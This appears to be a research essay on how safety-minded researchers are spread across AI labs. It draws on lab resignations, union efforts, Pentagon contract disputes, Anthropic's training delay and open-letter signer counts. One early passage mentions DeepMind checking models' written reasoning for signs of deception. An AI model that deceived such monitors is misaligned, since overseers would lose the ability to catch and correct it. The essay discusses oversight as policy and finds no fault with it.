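Turner resigned after the deal. He did not approach any rival lab, turned down OpenAI's safety team when it contacted him, and was unemployed when he published his essay. He knew of only one other person who had left over the contract, a director of Android security. So DeepMind lost a risk-aware researcher because of its own decision rather than a job offer from Anthropic.

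Turner also thought the contract made a catastrophe more likely. DeepMind relies heavily on reading a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, and he expected a secure military data centre to have nobody trained to do this.

### The union

DeepMind's staff had been protesting against military work since at least 2024. In 2025 Google dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, which helped start a union drive in London. In May, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind supported the drive. They had already joined a union, so the figure is a poor guide to their colleagues' views.

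The organisers want an independent ethics body and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*. DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that two unions asked a government committee on November 12 to order a ballot, and that a union official complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind said it had listened to both supporters and opponents of the union and had acted in good faith.

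According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), by December 1 organisers expected a vote soon among about 1,200 London employees. The union needs more votes for than against, so if half the employees voted, 301 votes in favour would be enough, or about a quarter of the office.

A union vote at DeepMind would be the closest any frontier lab has come to the binding vote in Broccardo and colleagues' model, since even a slightly uneasy engineer could support the union in secret. But staff would be voting on whether to have a union, not on whether to cancel a contract. Steinhorn also reports that DeepMind's lawyers think staff can bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday. A union limited to those matters could still help an objector facing dismissal.

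In October, DeepMind research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with researchers who quit because they feared AI would turn against humanity. A BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) found that several other DeepMind workers had also resigned or were about to.

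Her resignation seems to have produced the protesters' clearest gain so far. She published her employment contract, which barred her for life from criticising the company. Google says it does not enforce such terms against former employees and has changed them for new employees, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Steinhorn reports that after her campaign, Google also began considering changes to existing contracts. Such changes would protect people who want to warn about a catastrophe as well as those who object to weapons.

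Some employees who protest against military contracts also fear a catastrophe, as Turner's case shows, but a lab could lose most of the people with that fear and still have a rebellious workforce. Such protests are therefore weak evidence that DeepMind's staff would object to a dangerous launch.

### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is more worried about a few companies controlling AI than about humanity losing control of it. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) reports that he objected in an August 2026 essay to the idea that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power". He wants to share superintelligence as widely as possible. *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI* (Knapp, 2026) reports that he also considers it impossible for one benevolent superintelligence to be aligned with everyone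 at once.

Concentrated power is a real danger that many risk-aware researchers also fear, but Meta's leaders have given those who mainly fear human extinction little reason to apply. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, was one of the field's best-known sceptics about the risk of extinction. Meta can recruit when it wants to, since it attracted nearly as many people leaving DeepMind as Anthropic did. It had only five safety staff in the September 2025 tally, probably more because of what its leaders wanted and who was willing to work for them than because of competition from Anthropic.

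At least one senior person at Meta has publicly supported preparing for a slowdown. On July 28, 2026, its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition from employees of several labs. The same day, Zuckerberg complained in an interview that his rivals' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", and said that tightly controlling the technology would mean "abandoning our values". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* calls this the clearest split among the companies involved.

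The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The signers asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI in case they are needed, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had spoken to many of the signers, said they did not want a pause. Someone could agree with Zuckerberg about sharing AI widely and still want governments to be able to slow it down.

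Zhao's signature had no visible effect on Zuckerberg. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) points out that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all called for slower development in September, but Zuckerberg did not. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so even a chief scientist with the board's full support could not overrule him. Zhao may have had more success in private, on matters such as which tests to run before a launch.

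Zhao moved from OpenAI to Meta in 2025. If he was already concerned about the pace of AI, his move added a risk-aware researcher to a company with few of them, but OpenAI lost one. That would also suggest that Meta can hire such people without looking for them, by recruiting leading researchers for their technical skill.

### xAI

Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade, but xAI has only two or three people whose job is to reduce them, by Olson's count. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has advised the company. An outside adviser may be able to speak frankly to Musk but sees less of the daily work than an employee would.

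xAI co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced their departures within two days in February 2026, by which time half of the founding team had left, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. Both posted friendly farewells, and Musk implied that he had pushed them out. Neither departure looks like a protest over safety, so xAI's high turnover is not necessarily evaporative cooling.

Reports on the July petition mentioned signers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but not from xAI. xAI's engineers may be less worried, or more afraid of their employer.

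The Pentagon contracts allow a rough comparison between Google and xAI. Google had a respected safety group and months of internal protest, while xAI had almost no safety staff, yet a defence official listed both Google and SpaceX, xAI's owner, among the companies that had agreed to support all lawful military uses. The comparison is unfair to safety staff in one way, because they do not normally control military contracts, which are political and commercial decisions. They might have more influence over how a company tests a model.

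Meta and xAI raise a problem for the argument that Anthropic makes the least careful labs more dangerous. Suppose that without Anthropic, 100 of its researchers would be at other frontier labs, with 55 at OpenAI, 40 at DeepMind, four at Meta and one at xAI. These figures are invented, but most risk-aware researchers would surely prefer OpenAI or DeepMind. Anthropic would then have taken the fewest people from the labs with the weakest safety staff. But four more people would nearly double Meta's count of five, so even a small loss could matter there.

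### Safety staff and safety grades

Labs with more safety staff tend to get better marks for safety. In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute gave DeepMind a C and both Meta and xAI a D. It raised Meta to a D+ in the 2026 edition, still below Anthropic's C+.

Part of this pattern comes from how the institute grades companies. Its questionnaire asks about safety teams, so a company with a large team is likely to score better even if its managers ignore it. Safety staff also write the policies and test reports that graders read. A better comparison would leave out staffing and use only what companies did, such as how often they delayed a launch after a bad test result.

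Even that comparison would not show that safety staff make a lab more careful. Cautious leaders hire more safety staff, and worried researchers prefer to work for cautious leaders. The same leaders may also delay risky launches for their own reasons.

Suppose four labs each plan ten risky launches. Each of the first two has cautious leaders and 100 safety staff, and delays three launches. Each of the other two has incautious leaders and five safety staff, and delays none. These figures fit two explanations about equally well. Safety staff may bring about the delays, at a rate of about one for every 33 staff, in which case moving 50 of them from a cautious lab to an incautious one would shift one or two delays from the first lab to the second. Or the leaders may make every decision themselves, in which case moving the staff would change nothing.

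Comparing only labs with equally cautious leaders would help, but it is hard to tell how cautious a leader is. Judging by their public statements, Musk is far more worried about AI than Zuckerberg, yet xAI does not seem to employ more safety staff than Meta.

Following one lab over time has a similar drawback. OpenAI's safety staff left after its leaders had started giving more weight to products, so any later carelessness could be due to that change in priorities, the loss of staff or both.

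A lab that lost safety staff for reasons unrelated to its leaders' attitudes would provide better evidence. For example, if Britain banned non-compete terms like DeepMind's, Anthropic could hire DeepMind's London researchers more easily, even though Google's leaders had not changed. If DeepMind then lost many safety staff and stopped running some of its tests, while labs unaffected by the ban kept running theirs, the departures would be a likely cause.

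## Anthropic's decisions as a test of concentration

Anthropic's conduct is also evidence. If enough risk-aware staff can change a company's decisions, the lab that employs the most of them should sometimes give up money or time that its rivals keep. Anthropic did this at least twice in 2026, but it also dropped one of its best-known promises, and by November some of its former allies were calling it a danger.

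A costly decision by Anthropic is not by itself evidence for concentrating risk-aware researchers at one company, because Dario Amodei might have made the same choice with engineers who were indifferent to risk. Employees deserve credit only if they changed his mind, or if he would have decided differently had he not needed to consider how they would react.

### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic was willing to do military work. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that it was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. But Anthropic insisted on limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to Common Dreams, officials set a deadline of Friday, February 27, and threatened to end the partnership and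 declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms the day before the deadline.

Near the end of the talks, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Amodei told staff in a leaked memo that this phrase covered exactly the use that worried the company most, so Anthropic refused again. This is only Amodei's account, and The Decoder reports that he used the same memo to attack OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon.

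The refusal led the State and Treasury Departments to say that they too would stop using Anthropic's products, but it also had benefits. In early March, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's app had become the most downloaded in both the Apple and Android stores, and that the company had just had its best day ever for new users. One investor expected the affair to be a "net positive". Anthropic therefore sacrificed less than it first seemed, although Amodei could hardly have counted on the downloads when he refused.

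Several Anthropic employees publicly praised the decision. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that Amodei's position had won his employees' support and might help the company recruit idealistic engineers. But this support doesn't show that employees influenced the decision.

Two days before the deadline, Fortune (2026) reported that some outside commentators expected resignations if Anthropic gave in. If Amodei expected them too, his staff could have influenced him without saying anything. In Besley and Ghatak's model, people who joined for a mission lose motivation when a leader abandons it, so giving in would have harmed Anthropic more than it would have harmed a company whose engineers did not care about the mission. Concentration could plausibly affect a lab's decisions in this way, but the commentators were guessing. Amodei also led the refusal, and seems to have wanted it at least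 as much as his employees did.

The other labs behaved roughly as the critical-mass argument predicts. OpenAI and xAI accepted contracts for all lawful purposes, and at Google, Alex Turner's two-month campaign did not produce binding limits. But these companies differ from Anthropic in their leaders as well as their staff. A case in which Amodei wanted to sign and his employees stopped him would be much better evidence. Even then, risk-aware researchers might have had little to do with the outcome, because many engineers who don't fear an AI catastrophe also dislike mass surveillance.

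### A six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The announcement was part of a sequel to his September essay on slowing AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei explained that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called it "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

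The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, was less impressed. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. At least nine-tenths of the delay would therefore not postpone those capabilities. The main reason is presumably that Anthropic's other research continues, so its engineers can spend the six weeks finding better methods and start in January with a better plan.

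Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's commitments, an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei also wants a law requiring every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. The table gives the project's median estimates of how far each waiting period would delay two milestones if labs kept to it while AI took over more and more of their research.

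| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period works better because it applies to each new model and slows the use of AI to speed up AI research. Lifland still considers both versions too short. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement.

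Judging the six-week delay only by those two or three days would be unfair. Amodei's main purpose was to protect and align one model, and six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if it postponed nothing. Whether the delay shows that Anthropic will make sacrifices depends on how much the company lost, and releasing a model later could lose it a lot of sales.

Some evidence suggests that employees contributed to this decision, since Anthropic cited them when explaining its policy. In early September, Fortune (2026) quoted a post in which Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders and "many of our employees" had signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI. The company promised to say more in the coming weeks about how it would help. The post came out several days before Jacob Coxon resigned, so Amodei's first essay on the subject would probably have appeared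 even if Coxon had stayed. But because senior leaders signed the same letter, it does not show that employees pushed reluctant managers.

OpenAI also paused training. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced it to, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI acted after an accident, while Anthropic says it acted before one, which is to Anthropic's credit. But OpenAI paused even though it had lost many of its best-known safety researchers, so a pause is weak evidence that a lab has a critical mass of them.

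### The promise Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, the month of the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally if it could not make its models safe enough. Controlplane Labs' *Cannot in Good Conscience* treats the revision as an example of how commercial and government pressure makes voluntary promises collapse.

People who worry about AI risk do not all want to pause alone, so Anthropic's decision may not be a failure of critical mass. It looks like one because the company with the most risk-aware staff gave up a promise that those staff might have been expected to defend. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.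 An employee who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% could agree with all of this, and a staff vote on the old promise might have gone either way.

The change also affects how employees can object. Under the old policy, an engineer who thought a model too dangerous could point to a written rule and ask whether the company was following it. Now the engineer has to persuade managers that a pause is a good idea, despite any commercial arguments against it. The November delay shows that managers may still choose to wait, but employees would have no promise to cite if they didn't. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had made a similar complaint to Fortune about earlier slowdowns, asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of "ad hoc decisions".

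There is little public evidence of how Anthropic's staff reacted to the change. If few of them protested publicly, they may have agreed with it, argued against it in private or decided that protest was useless. Only the last two would suggest that the company had ignored many objectors.

### Former allies

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called the company "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers cited the dropped promise. The signers included safety researchers, but also people who want AI to develop faster and presumably had other reasons to embarrass Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

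Even so, some in the safety community are angry at Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Adler as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This is evidence of his acquaintances' opinions, not of whether Anthropic's employees influence its decisions. But the case for spreading researchers across labs assumes that the main danger comes from the least careful lab, and these opinions challenge that assumption. A fairly careful lab that is well ahead may be more dangerous than a reckless one that is far behind. If Adler's acquaintances are right, objectors are most needed at Anthropic, and the concern should be whether researchers there do object.

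Another criticism, from a critic who admits to presenting only one side, is that Anthropic's founders sped up AI development at OpenAI while describing their work as safety research. Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. According to the journalist Karen Hao, he wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues favored a more gradual approach. He argued that OpenAI should build the larger model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. Most of Anthropic's seven founders also worked on a 2020 paper showing that language models improve predictably with size, data and computing power.

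The critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and gives this group much of the blame. Nobody can check that estimate, and Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Altman also wanted larger models. Still, the history is awkward for both sides of the argument about sorting. People who want to spread worried researchers across labs would have put them at OpenAI, where this group was working in 2019, and the group helped OpenAI go faster. The group was also close and had influential leaders, which is roughly what supporters of the critical-mass argument recommend.

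### Dissent inside the company

Anthropic loses researchers who are worried about AI risk as well as gaining them. In mid-February, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that leading safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within a week, warning of the risks. Anthropic's reputation for safety was evidently not enough to keep those who left it.

Coxon's resignation in September drew public attention for longer. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Julie Menin, the Speaker of the New York City Council, asked him to testify on October 5 as the council considered a package of AI bills. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke outside its headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human help. He had not exposed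 any particular misconduct, though many people called him a whistleblower. Stanciuc points out that Coxon considered both labs' safety work inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, but did not call it fake.

His former colleagues reacted mildly. Some called his posts "broadly accurate", according to paddo, and Evan Hubinger kept leading alignment science after publicly agreeing with him. Anthropic's staff can evidently say without much fear that AI might kill everyone, which employees at some companies could not do. But saying so does not take much courage when Amodei says much the same and the company printed a similar warning in its documents for investors. A harder test would be whether an employee could publicly oppose a specific decision, such as the start of a training run, and keep their influence.

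Shared beliefs may make that sort of objection rarer. Coxon says researchers at the labs can see the dangers clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He told Mills there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped people justify pushing ahead. If nearly everyone at a company believes its rivals are worse, they can answer almost any objection by pointing to those rivals, even if many of them worry about AI. This is the groupthink that Joe Carlsmith feared.

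Leaders can reinforce such a belief by treating it as obvious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. An outsider can publish that complaint at no risk, but a new employee who agrees has to decide whether to raise it with colleagues who chose the company partly because they believe in its plan.

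### Shares and newcomers

Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so an employee who owned 0.001% of it had shares worth about $17.6 million. If a long delay to a new model reduced the share price by 5%, that employee would lose $880,000. Someone who argues for the delay is therefore asking colleagues who own shares to accept a loss too.

In Broccardo and colleagues' model of voting, investors with small holdings in many firms lose almost nothing when one firm behaves well. Anthropic's employees are in nearly the opposite position, since they may have most of their wealth in one company. But $880,000 is a small loss to a rich person who sincerely thinks that the delay could save millions of lives. The shares may do more harm by making employees want to believe that the delay is unnecessary.

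Coxon told Mills that he had no vested shares in Anthropic, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" its valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly. His case fits the idea that people with less to lose object more, but it is one case, and Hubinger, who had been at Anthropic much longer, spoke out the next day.

Becoming rich can also make people more independent. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. Once Anthropic's employees can sell their shares freely, some of them will be able to resign without ever needing another job. The listing might therefore discourage objections for a while and then lead to several at once. Researchers could test this by comparing how often employees resign or sign public letters just before and just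 after they become free to sell. Anthropic listed its shares only in November, so it is too early to tell.

Anthropic still announced the training delay 11 days after the listing. But it must have decided on the delay by November, when the pretraining would have started, so the announcement is weak evidence of how the company will behave after a few years of reporting quarterly results.

Growth may change Anthropic as much as the shares do. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. It had about 2,500 employees by June and more than 5,000 by late November, so roughly half of its November staff had been there for less than six months.

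Suppose, using invented shares, that 30% of the 2,500 employees in June (750 people) were risk-aware, and that 10% of the next 2,500 were. Anthropic would then have 1,000 risk-aware employees, a third more than before, but they would make up only 20% of the staff. In Centola and colleagues' experiment, 30% would probably have been enough to change a group's habit, but 20% would not. Anthropic could therefore leave other labs worse off by taking their risk-aware people, yet be no better itself because those people would lose their influence over it.

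### What other labs copied

Amodei writes that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about their reason. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail".

If this is true, it answers part of the complaint about sorting. A researcher who leaves Google DeepMind and names a practice that Anthropic has and DeepMind lacks uses voice as well as exit, and does so when managers are most likely to listen. But Amodei benefits if people believe this account, and he does not say in his essay which practices spread this way. A rival can also satisfy candidates with a promise it doesn't keep. OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power helped it keep safety researchers, but they never got most of that computing power.

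Outsiders can follow the Pentagon dispute in more detail. According to The Decoder, Altman called the Pentagon's negotiator on February 25, the day after Amodei received his ultimatum, and reached a rough agreement within a day. On February 27 Altman told CNBC that OpenAI and most of the field shared Anthropic's limits, as OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) reports. OpenAI nevertheless accepted the Pentagon's demand that its models be available for all lawful uses. It argued that running the models only in the cloud would prevent them from controlling autonomous weapons. Anthropic had considered that safeguard and rejected it as inadequate.

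Employees and the public were angry, and Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Within days OpenAI had strengthened the wording of the contract. Anthropic's refusal had given critics something to compare the deal with, and some of those critics worked at OpenAI. If those employees had all moved to Anthropic already, Altman would have faced fewer complaints from people he needed. So this episode supports the value of having both one lab that refuses such a deal and critical employees at the labs that would accept it.

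The idea of slowing frontier AI development is harder to credit to Anthropic. Altman had said by the end of July that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development", more than a month before Amodei published his first essay on the subject. Employees of several labs were already calling for the same thing. Amodei may still have made the idea more respectable.

Outside evaluators are a better example, because Anthropic promised them employee-like access in September and Altman matched that promise within the month. By the end of November, Amodei writes, evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But the Hugging Face incident had also given OpenAI its own reasons to invite outsiders in.

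This practice could make up for some of the objectors other labs have lost. An evaluator at OpenAI could see much of what a departed safety researcher used to see, and would have no unvested OpenAI shares to protect. OpenAI could not end the evaluator's career as easily as an employee's. But the evaluator would initially know fewer of the engineers, and managers could still launch the model despite a warning.

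## Open letters signed by lab employees

An open letter links each signer's opinion to an employer and a date. It can include worried engineers who work on chips or pretraining, whom a count of safety staff would miss. Employees of AI companies have signed several such letters since 2018. The names give only a rough measure of how willing each workforce is to object, because people also consider what a letter asks for, who else has signed and what their managers think of it.

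### Google's drone petition

In September 2017, Google agreed to supply AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage. Employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the work and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. More than 3,100 people had signed by early April 2018, according to The Washington Times (2018), and the total later passed 4,000.

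Google's managers defended the Maven contract at first. But on June 1, Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told her staff that Google would let it lapse the following March, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). At least a dozen employees had resigned over the issue. Google gave up a lot of expected revenue. Its executives had described Maven as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept (2018) reported that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

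The petition changed Google more than the Pentagon, because Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). The signers were objecting to war, and many may not have feared an AI catastrophe. Anthropic did not exist yet, so the petition gives some idea of what Google's staff could achieve before a safety-branded lab began hiring them.

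### Nearly everyone at OpenAI

After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, employees signed a letter saying they might quit and join him at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed by the end of the following Monday. This was the largest share of a workforce to sign any of the letters, though the letter had nothing to do with making AI safer. The board held out at first, but Altman was back within days.

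OpenAI's board opposed the letter, but several executives were among the first 500 or so signers, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). An employee who expected those executives to win had a good reason to sign, and anyone who refused would soon have stood out. The threat to quit was also unusually credible. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, according to the text quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*.

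The letter is nearly useless as a measure of attitudes to risk because only 23 people did not sign. If all of the roughly 30 safety researchers in Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate were there at the time, at least seven signed, and probably far more. Some may have thought the board had behaved badly, while others may have wanted to protect their jobs and the value of their shares.

### Two letters from 2024

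In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a much riskier letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that employees are among the few people who can hold the labs to account, but that confidentiality agreements keep them quiet. They asked companies to do four things:

- allow criticism about risk, without taking away shares from people who voice it
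- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

Eleven signers came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Only five still worked at these companies, and the four at OpenAI signed anonymously. Nobody signed as a current employee of Anthropic, perhaps because its staff had less to complain about. So many signers came from OpenAI probably because its exit agreements had caused a scandal the month before.

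OpenAI had already backed away from the harshest of those agreements when the letter came out. Google was slower to do so, as Sofia Liguori's contract showed more than two years later.

In September, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a larger letter supporting SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for severe harms, and would have protected whistleblowers. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* cites a count of 37 signers who worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September.

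xAI's head of legal also signed. Elon Musk supported the bill, though, so this signer was agreeing with the boss.

### The Pentagon letters

In February 2026, while Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's terms, employees of Google and OpenAI published the letter *We Will Not Be Divided*. It asked the leaders of both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, the signers believed the Pentagon was playing the companies against each other, and that this would work "only if none of us know where the others stand". The three engineers in the earlier example had the same problem, since each would object if the other two did.

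The organisers verified signatures but let people hide their names from the public. On the evening of Thursday, February 26, the letter had more than 160 signers from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI. By Saturday it had 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. The total was close to 900 by March 10.

OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned, saying that the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons had "deserved more deliberation than they got". Altman then renegotiated part of the agreement's wording.

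The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google employees who worked on AI wrote to Jeff Dean asking for the same limits. In April, hundreds wrote to Pichai asking him to refuse all classified military work (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). One DeepMind researcher said that the employees' letter eventually reached about 1,000 signatures. Google signed its contract anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military (Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

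OpenAI had fewer signers than Google but conceded more. A lawyer at the research group LawAI told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against mass surveillance that Google's did not, although OpenAI had made less of its contract public. OpenAI also faced a customer boycott of ChatGPT. At Google, many employees had not heard of the deal because managers never clearly announced it.

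Google's change since 2018 has simpler explanations than the loss of its most principled staff to Anthropic, and its employees would probably have lost influence even if none of them had left. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers, and that Google had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that employees had used to organise. Google could also point to rivals that had accepted the same terms, and to the punishment Anthropic received for refusing them.

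### Pacing the Frontier

The petition *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, is the best letter for comparing labs, because people at most of them signed the same text on the same day. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the petition, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The petition appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. A copy of the first-day list has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous, and Willison later reported a total of 1,324.

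OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition within a day, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was publicly hostile to the idea. Altman, Dario Amodei and Musk called for slower development that September, but the Hugging Face incident may have prompted them more than the petition did.

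The earlier table of 2024 departures from OpenAI included ten people whose destinations were not established. Four of them signed the petition as employees of Anthropic: Steven Bills, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov and William Saunders. With Jan Leike and John Schulman, that makes at least six of the 15 people in the table (40%) who have worked at Anthropic at some point, compared with the two (13%) known before. The four may have gone somewhere else first, and they may have left OpenAI for reasons unrelated to Anthropic.

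Other labs still employ worried people, some of them in important jobs. At least six of OpenAI's signers worked on pretraining, including David Clyde, who described feeling "quite afraid" of any future without a negotiated slowdown soon. At least eight of Meta's 62 signers worked in alignment, preparedness, safety or frontier risk, although the September 2025 tally had found only five safety staff in the whole company. Either Meta had hired more safety staff since then or the tally had missed some.

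### Spreading the signers evenly

On the evening of July 28, the AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the number of signers at three companies with the number of LinkedIn users who listed each company as their employer. Mowshowitz reproduces the figures. The last two columns of the table add the number of signers each company would have if all three had the same signing rate.

| | Employees on LinkedIn | Signers | Share who signed | Signers at an equal rate | Actual number compared with equal rate |
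|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% | 232 | 314 more |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% | 437 | 87 fewer |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% | 426 | 227 fewer |

The three companies together had 1,095 signers among 26,259 employees, a rate of 4.2%. If employees at each company had signed at that rate, OpenAI would have had about 437 signers and Google about 426. By this crude measure, sorting reduced the number of signers by a fifth at OpenAI and by more than half at Google.

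The effect looks smaller when measured in teams. If employees were grouped at random into teams of ten and signers were spread evenly across the companies, 35% of teams at each company would include a signer. At the actual rates, 64% of teams at Anthropic would, compared with 29% at OpenAI and 18% at Google. The uneven spread reduces the total number of teams with a signer by 7%, from about 911 to about 843. It mostly changes which company has those teams, so it matters mainly to someone who thinks Google or OpenAI needs objectors more than Anthropic does.

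An even spread is only one possible comparison. Another is a world without Anthropic, where a share s of its 546 signers would work at OpenAI or Google. A first guess for s, based on the list of experienced safety researchers, is 0.7, which would give the two companies 382 more signers than the 549 they have. But Anthropic's signers include recruiters and account executives, who might otherwise work outside AI. If s were 0.3, the increase would be only 164.

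### Problems with the calculation

The headcounts are doubtful. LinkedIn showed 5,567 people at Anthropic in July, but Fortune had put its staff at about 2,500 the month before. If Fortune's figure is more accurate, about 22% of Anthropic's employees signed, and by the same calculation OpenAI is missing 29% of its potential signers and Google is missing 59%.

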